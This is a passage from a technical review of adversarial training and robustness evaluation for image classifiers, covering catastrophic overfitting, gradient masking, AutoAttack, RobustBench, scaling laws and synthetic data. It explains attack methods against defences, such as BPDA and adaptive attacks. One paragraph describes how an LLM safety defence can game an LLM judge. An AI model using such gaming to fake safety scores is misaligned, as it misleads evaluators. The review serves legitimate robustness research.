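Collapse can be unpredictable, as results on ImageNet show. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% robust accuracy with plain FGSM and 0.1% with a random start. De Jorge and colleagues got the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% for a random start. They got 17.1% with N-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that repeating ImageNet runs with different random seeds took too much compute, so chance may explain the disagreement.

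### Methods and theories from 2025 and 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than 20 methods at 8/255 with the same settings and no extra data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for some of them, with Pan's later method in the last row. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
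|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Pan's reset method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |

NuAT (2021) penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. LIET (2025) tries to remove label information from the training attack. It comes within half a point of PGD on all three datasets and takes well under half the time.

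Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The claim is strongest against their plain PGD run, which scored 44.3% on CIFAR-10. But they averaged the weights over training for the fast methods, so PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison. Among the methods in their benchmark, only LIET beats it, by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet. They also tested the checkpoint with the best validation result, which hides later collapses, and even plain FGSM scored 37.3% on CIFAR-10 this way.

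*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a method that adapts the norm used for the FGSM step and takes 1.02 times as much computation as plain FGSM training. It avoided collapse at 8/255. With a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs, it reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 0.9 points below PGD training with averaged weights.

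Newer theories concern what the network has learned. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They report that the perturbations contain triggers that distinguish the classes, much as in label leaking. They propose repairing a collapsed network by fine-tuning or reinitialising some of its weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes, which could equally be a cause or a result of the collapse.

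Pan describes the collapse as the weights drifting in a way that the training loss does little to correct. Moving in a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under 10-step PGD throughout. The loss may be this flat only at the start of a collapse, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double within an epoch.

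Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to only 7.9%. The reset cannot fix plain FGSM training on its own because the average drifts too, so Pan combined it with penalties that keep the outputs on original and attacked images close together.

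Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there came from the penalties. Pan tested only at 8/255, a budget at which even training with a random start can avoid collapse in a short run.

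## Measuring robustness with attacks stronger than the training attack

A network trained on FGSM examples can have almost perfect accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD. Similarly, a PGD-trained network might have weaknesses that PGD misses. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defence only with its training attack, even if that attack is the strongest one known, because training has tuned the network against it.

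Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, so errors in testing nearly always make a model look better than it is, and adding more attacks can lower its score but never raise it. Random testing does little to correct this. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure may find it quickly.

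### Two weaknesses of the usual PGD test

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute many inflated robustness scores to PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

With a fixed step size, the search can jump back and forth across a maximum, as in the earlier two-pixel example, and extra steps then achieve little. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven step sizes on four adversarially trained networks, and the loss tended to level off below what a better search could reach. Reporting a large number of steps therefore doesn't show that an attack was strong.

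Attacks that maximize cross-entropy can fail because this loss depends on the scale of the logits, as defensive distillation had already shown. When the logits are large enough, single-precision arithmetic rounds the tiny gradient to exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD does not move. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. The network's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under an attack using cross-entropy, and 40.2% under a group of different attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

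### Defences that hide their gradients

The scale problem is one form of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguished three causes and found a way around each:

- Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient. Rounding pixel values to a few levels, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Since rounding barely changes the image, the approximation can be the identity function, which passes the gradient through unaltered. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
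- Others add randomness, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third kind runs a long optimisation on each input before classifying it, and gradients passed back through all those steps vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables, chosen so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the optimisation.

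Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, which was tested on MNIST.

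The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One, which trained partly on examples made for an earlier network, kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at 0.031, and nothing Athalye and colleagues tried contradicted its published claims. They believed the network did not obfuscate gradients, and noted that its designers had run all the usual checks for masking. PGD training also changes only the network's weights, so an attacker has no random or non-differentiable part to bypass. Weights alone can mask gradients, as single-step training shows, but this is probably harder when a multi-step attack searches the ball throughout training.

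### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a reader suspicious:

| Test | Suspicious result |
|---|---|
| One-step against multi-step attacks | The one-step attack finds more errors |
| Black-box against white-box attacks | The black-box attack finds more errors |
| Unlimited budget | Some images still resist |
| Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the ball | It finds errors that gradient attacks missed |
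| A much larger budget | Accuracy hardly falls |

Each of these results suggests that the gradient attack has failed. For instance, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is missing adversarial examples it could have found.

A defence can pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat passing the tests as proof that a defence was sound, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves written that the tests might not cover every case.

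### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. For each attack, the last column gives the largest gap, across the 49 non-random models they tested, between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the most effective of the four on that model.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image | Largest gap |
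|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Adaptive steps that raise the loss | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, margin ratio | The same, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random changes, using only the class scores | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

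Three of the four attacks failed badly on some model, but for every model, at least one worked well. The two Auto-PGD attacks take up to 1,000 gradient steps per image, compared with the 7 that Mądry and colleagues used in training on CIFAR-10.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of an L∞ ball, to search widely. It also carries over a quarter of its previous movement into each new step. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

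In the two-pixel example, PGD with a fixed step kept oscillating. Resuming from the better point with half the step reaches a loss of 0.3825, and halving the step again raises it to 0.3831, just below the maximum of 0.3833.

The second Auto-PGD attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write z_y for the logit of the correct class, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three highest logits in order. The untargeted form is

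DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃).

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays at −0.5, while the ordinary margin loss would go from −2 to −200. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The DLR loss is positive only when the image is misclassified, and it lies between −1 and 0 when the image is classified correctly.

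AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which puts the logit of the chosen wrong class in the numerator and replaces z₃ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without that replacement, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class and the correct class was the highest.

Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR reduced accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%.

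### How far the scores fell

Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for 48 of the 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in the original test, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The table includes three models not yet discussed. TRADES is a variant of PGD training with a different loss. Bilateral adversarial training is a 2019 method intended to be faster. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which is meant to make its gradients useless to an attacker.

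| Model | Data and L∞ budget | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| FGSM with a random start | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Free training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 52.4% | 18.50% |
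| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9% | 26.93% |

The drop for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is only 1.8 points when measured from the 45.8% in their 2017 paper. Small drops can still change a ranking. Free training scored slightly higher than PGD training under 20-step PGD, but 2.6 points lower than Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack.

Testing with a single loss can greatly overstate a network's robustness. On the bilateral network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 69.6% accuracy, more than the original paper reported, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left 29.7%.

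On MNIST, Square Attack was stronger than the gradient attacks against Mądry and colleagues' network too. It reduced accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for either version of Auto-PGD. This is a mild case of the second warning sign in the earlier list. The thresholds in the network's first layer may be the cause, since they remove the gradient for many pixels.

### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its leaderboards, and Bunzel calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. The organisers run the test themselves instead of copying the defenders' figures. Croce and colleagues require models to have input gradients that are generally nonzero, produce deterministic outputs, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These conditions exclude the kinds of designs that Athalye and colleagues broke, because no standard attack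 works reliably on them. The organisers acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can also provide real robustness.

Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model for the organisers. They may list a model temporarily using results from its designers' own AutoAttack run, but they mark those results as unverified.

If designers rely on one group of attacks, they may favour models that happen to defeat AutoAttack. RobustBench has two safeguards against this. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes results from outside researchers. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and custom attacks as complementary.

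MeanSparse (2024) shows why that column matters. It makes a trained network's internal features sparser by adding an operation to the network. On CIFAR-10, this seemed to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest figure in Bunzel's comparison. But RobustBench also lists a result from Auto-PGD with BPDA that lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records that the same kind of attack reduced robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the network without the addition.

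### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence. By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included one, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, though they did not always reduce accuracy to 0%. They needed no new techniques. The defenders had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

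Many of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step broke the defence. Another defence checked whether a little noise changed the logits unusually, and reportedly detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD examples stood out because PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead steered the logits towards those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of the altered images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

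Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, and for the k-winners-take-all design it kept falling as the attacks got stronger. AutoAttack left 18.5%. Square Attack had done over 10 points better than the gradient attacks, which would have triggered AutoAttack's warning. Croce and colleagues reduced the figure to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues saw that the loss was a series of tiny plateaus, so they averaged gradients from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradients per image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, so the design had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

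Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum. AutoAttack seems nearly sufficient for an ordinary network trained with PGD. Croce and colleagues found that the best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only a few hundredths of a point. But a defence with an unusual component also needs an attack aimed at that component.

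### Recent work on evaluation

Some researchers have looked for better measures of robustness in the path PGD takes. In an August 2026 study, Durgule trained small networks on images of clothing, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded every step of 20-step attacks. The two networks' average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that the loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness.

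However, the comparison mixes two budgets. The losses were measured at 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also close (73.0% and 75.3%). The 60-point gap appeared only at 0.2, where the first network's accuracy fell to 8.4% and the second's to 68.2%. Gradient direction is more informative. At 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients early in the attack was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, although their robust accuracies were similar. Smooth gradients are therefore weak evidence of robustness, at least in these small networks, which Durgule did not test with AutoAttack.

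Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation is becoming harder as the field turns from image classifiers to language models. For image classifiers, an Lp ball defines which changes are allowed and people can agree on whether a label is wrong, yet robustness to those changes is still largely unsolved after a decade. For language models, researchers rarely limit what an attacker may write, and "harmful" output has no formal definition. Gradient search works poorly on text, and people were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods did.

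Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence with an output filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score while remaining vulnerable wherever the judge is wrong. This resembles testing a network only with its training attack. They also discuss the opposing view, that the work has become harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They advise keeping some narrow, well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress.

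### What to ask of a robustness figure

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations, with the warning that a useless defence could pass it and that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item. Before believing a figure, a reader should look for at least the following:

- **The threat model and clean accuracy.** The paper should give the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows.
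- **The attack settings.** These include the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts. Doubling the number of steps should make little difference.
- **Different kinds of attack.** At least one should work without gradients. Two nearly identical versions of PGD add little.
- **The worst result for each image.** Attacks often break different images. On the bilateral network, the best single attack left 29.1%, but all four together left 26.9%.
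- **Accuracy at a range of budgets.** It should fall to the level of guessing when the budget is large enough.
- **An adaptive attack on anything unusual.** It should target the complete defence, including any filter or detector.
- **The number of test images.** With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a one-point improvement may be chance. With 10,000 images it is 0.5 points.
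- **The code and the exact weights tested.** Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as they did evaluating them.

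## Overfitting, data and compute

Networks can look far more robust on training images than on the test images researchers use to measure robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network whose average loss on its PGD training examples was only 0.0218. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.693, so the network misclassified at most about 3% of its training examples. Under 20-step PGD, it misclassified 54.2% of test images. The same architecture trained without an attack misclassified only 4.8% of unaltered test images.

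### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that such a gap can appear even in a simple problem. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a fixed pattern of d numbers. Each input is the pattern multiplied by its label y, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each value. The learner doesn't know the pattern, but can estimate it by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. The estimate serves as the weights w of a linear classifier.

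With n examples, each weight is the true pattern value plus an estimation error of typical size σ/√n. In an ordinary test, these errors have random signs and mostly cancel. But an L∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the L1 norm sums the absolute values of the weights. The errors can't cancel in that sum, so the attacker gains from nearly every badly estimated weight.

In a made-up case, every pattern value is +1 or −1, d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The average margin before the attack is then about 1 per input value. The table shows how much of that margin the attacker can remove.

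| Training examples | Margin removed, per value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.08 | over 99.99% | about 29% |
| 10 | 0.75 | over 99.99% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A robust classifier exists in this problem, but training on a single example gives near-perfect clean accuracy and no robustness. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy at any d, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d. They also proved that no learning method can do much better, since every method needs at least a constant times ε²√d/log d examples.

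The formula is for Gaussian data, which photographs are not, so it doesn't give the number of images CIFAR-10 would need. The gap also depends on the type of data. In a second problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, inputs take only two values, and a classifier that first applies a threshold needs no extra examples. This fits the MNIST network described earlier, which learned thresholds and generalised well.

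### Robust overfitting

The effects of a data shortage also appear during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that robust test accuracy often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. They saw this robust overfitting on several datasets, including ImageNet, and under both L∞ and L2 attacks. It surprised people because ordinary training can usually continue long after a deep network fits the data perfectly without making it worse on test images.

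Robey and colleagues saw the same curve in their PGD-trained network. Robust test accuracy jumped when they reduced the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell for the rest of the run. The same thing happened with two variants of PGD training: TRADES, which adds a penalty when the outputs on original and attacked images differ, and MART, which gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. The table compares the best checkpoint with the last one, using ten-step PGD to measure robust accuracy.

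| Training method | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7% | 39.9% | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| TRADES | 47.9% | 42.3% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| MART | 49.1% | 41.1% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the fall in robust accuracy. The size of that fall depends on the attack. The PGD-trained network lost 6.8 points under ten-step PGD but only 1.7 under Auto-PGD.

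The simplest remedy is early stopping: testing checkpoints on held-out images and keeping the most robust one. Rice and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the gains newer training methods had reported over plain PGD training. They also tried weight penalties and data augmentation, but none of these, used alone, did significantly better than early stopping.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights. After every update, the program replaces the copy with, for example, 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the current weights. The program tests this copy instead of the current weights. Averaging smooths out late updates that fit individual training images, and it accounts for the six-point lead that PGD training with averaging has over plain PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

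Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images. The problem becomes

min over θ of max over v of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ],

where v is a change to the weights that may be only a small fraction of the size of each layer's weights. The program first attacks the images as usual. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Wu, Xia and Wang found that the gap between training and test robustness was smaller in such flat regions. RobustBench lists their TRADES-trained network at 56.17% under AutoAttack, about three points above the original TRADES network.

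Researchers disagree about the cause. Robey and colleagues blame the attacker's use of cross-entropy, and their margin-based method avoided the decline. But runs with far more data also avoid it while keeping the usual kind of objective. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained with TRADES on millions of generated images and tested the last checkpoint, without early stopping. Robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52% when they tripled training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs. The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, and a lack of data seems to be a large part of it.

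### Larger networks

Robust classification also needs a larger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but an L∞ attacker can move each point anywhere in a small square around it, and the line may cut through some of those squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the smallest networks learned from PGD training to give every image the same label. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on every image, and no attack can raise it. If the outputs depend on the image, an attack can exploit that to raise the loss. A network too small to keep its worst-case loss below 2.30 therefore does better on the min-max problem by ignoring the image.

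Larger networks trained only on unaltered images also resisted one-step attacks somewhat better, especially when the allowed perturbation was small. As networks grew, attacks built on one transferred less well to another, because the networks' gradients were less similar.

Extra capacity alone mostly helped networks fit the training images and did little for robustness on new ones. Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a version whose layers were ten times wider. After PGD training, the loss on attacked versions of the 50,000 training images was 1.11 for the original network and 0.0218 for the wider one. Accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

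### Extra and synthetic images

Robust training requires more images, but they don't all need human labels. In the table for the Gaussian problem, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy. That classifier can then label any number of further inputs for robust training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this closes the gap in the Gaussian problem. For CIFAR-10, they used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 extra photographs from a larger collection. Adversarial training on the combined set reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

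Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. They trained the generator only on the original CIFAR-10 training images, and their best network still reached 66.11%. One plausible reason is that the generator produces images that fall between the training images, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise individual training images.

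Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) then raised the score to 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by training on up to 50 million images from a newer diffusion model.

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Wu and colleagues trained one for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures to measure how the share of synthetic images affects the result. They measured robustness with 40-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

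| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies, and the network did almost as well with no real images. Comparison with the first row probably overstates the benefit, because a long run on only 50,000 images is prone to robust overfitting, and early stopping would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

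### A scaling law for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted formulas that predict a network's robustness from its size and training data. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings. With few exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once.

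They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means that the two sets of features have the same statistics. With the published values filled in, their main formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is the test loss, which combines the losses on original and attacked images. The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is a floor that remains however large N and D become. Lower-quality images raise this floor and shrink the second term, so generating more of them helps less.

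Progress along this curve is slow because halving the first term requires a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second requires about 20 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants in two stages. They first used 40 training runs on images from their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, and then set the two quality exponents using three other generator settings. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of images not used in the fit. It did badly on the worst images, with an FID of 35.5, so they built a more complicated formula for those, which led to similar conclusions.

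### Cost and the best use of it

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the computation for one weight update in forward passes. An ordinary update takes about three, because a backward pass requires twice as much computation as a forward pass. In their method, ten PGD steps take about 20, because a backward pass that computes only the input gradient requires less computation. One more forward pass on the original images and about six for the TRADES loss bring the total to 27, nine times the computation of ordinary training.

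Training their networks took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations in total, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. Much of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

They used this formula to work out how best to split a fixed computation budget between network size and number of images. Both should grow roughly as the square root of the computation. By this measure, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its budget. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than theirs. The optimum is also fairly flat, so halving the network's size requires only about 10% more training, which can be worthwhile if the network will run many times afterward.

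### The record run and its recipe

Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to train a network with 366 million weights. It saw 500 million synthetic samples drawn from 300 million different images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. The main settings were:

- **Attack:** 10 PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.
- **Loss:** TRADES with a robustness weight of 5, and labels softened by 0.1.
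- **Weight updates:** stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005, and a learning rate that rises and then falls along a cosine curve.
- **Weight averaging:** a decay rate of 0.995.

The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, often rounded to 74%, and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, scored 71.7%.

For the record network, at an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts a loss of 0.70, made up of about 0.06 from the network term, 0.08 from the data term and 0.56 from the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 74%. Even with unlimited network size and unlimited images from the same generator, the floor would remain. It makes up four fifths of the predicted loss, so accuracy would level off near 84%.

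### The predicted ceiling

A perfect generator, with an FID of 0, would lower the floor to 0.48. At that floor, the straight line gives a ceiling of 89.8%, which Bartoldson and colleagues report as "near 90%". This is close to their rough estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images. They attribute the human errors to attacks that change what a picture shows.

Reaching human-level accuracy would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors, and about 700 million times the computation of the record run. Under the published formula, the best use of that budget would be to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. Its predicted accuracy would still be only about 89%.

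These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, because none of the networks behind the curve and the straight line came near 90%. The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a ceiling of about 87% on the same straight line. The ceiling also applies only to one family of networks, one training recipe and one budget. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better algorithms and architectures, and they say that other datasets and other networks, such as vision transformers, need separate study.

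### Where the scores stand

A vision transformer has since passed the record. Earlier transformers had trailed convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since transformers need a lot of data. They trained a large transformer for 10,000 epochs using the synthetic images of Wang and colleagues. The model, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. Both the larger network and the longer training helped. After 2,000 epochs, a smaller transformer scored 71.31% and the large one 72.17%.

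The table puts these CIFAR-10 results in order, all for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Year | Work | Extra images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Wu, Xia and Wang | None | 56.17% |
| 2021 | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | Synthetic | 66.11% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Synthetic | 70.69% |
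| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Synthetic | 74.97% |

Data account for much of the rise, but the networks, losses and training lengths also changed, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points over an earlier record of 71.07%, but their gain over the 2024 network is 1.3 points. Bunzel's comparison includes one higher figure, for MeanSparse, but MeanSparse fell below the 2024 network under a custom attack.

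The transformer also improved on earlier scores in two other tests. Its accuracy under attack was 86.06% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, up from 84.97%, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 with the usual L∞ budget, up from 42.67%. It still misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-100 images under attack.

Transformers had already taken the lead on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs. RobustBench lists a large transformer from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) with 59.56% accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and 78.92% on unaltered images. This budget is smaller than the one used on CIFAR-10, so the scores are not directly comparable.

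### AI agents as designers of training methods

The scaling results make better algorithms the most promising way forward, and researchers have begun to ask whether AI agents can invent them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 machine-learning research problems for agents. In one of them, the agent had to improve adversarial training against L∞ attacks. It could change the attack used in training and the loss for the weight update, but not the data, networks, optimiser, learning-rate schedule or test attacks. This ruled out extra images and larger networks, which had brought large gains elsewhere.

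Each agent saw working code for established methods, including PGD training, TRADES, MART, and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. The agent had 20 actions and at most three test runs. The tests used a small network on MNIST, two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, so a method had to work in several settings.

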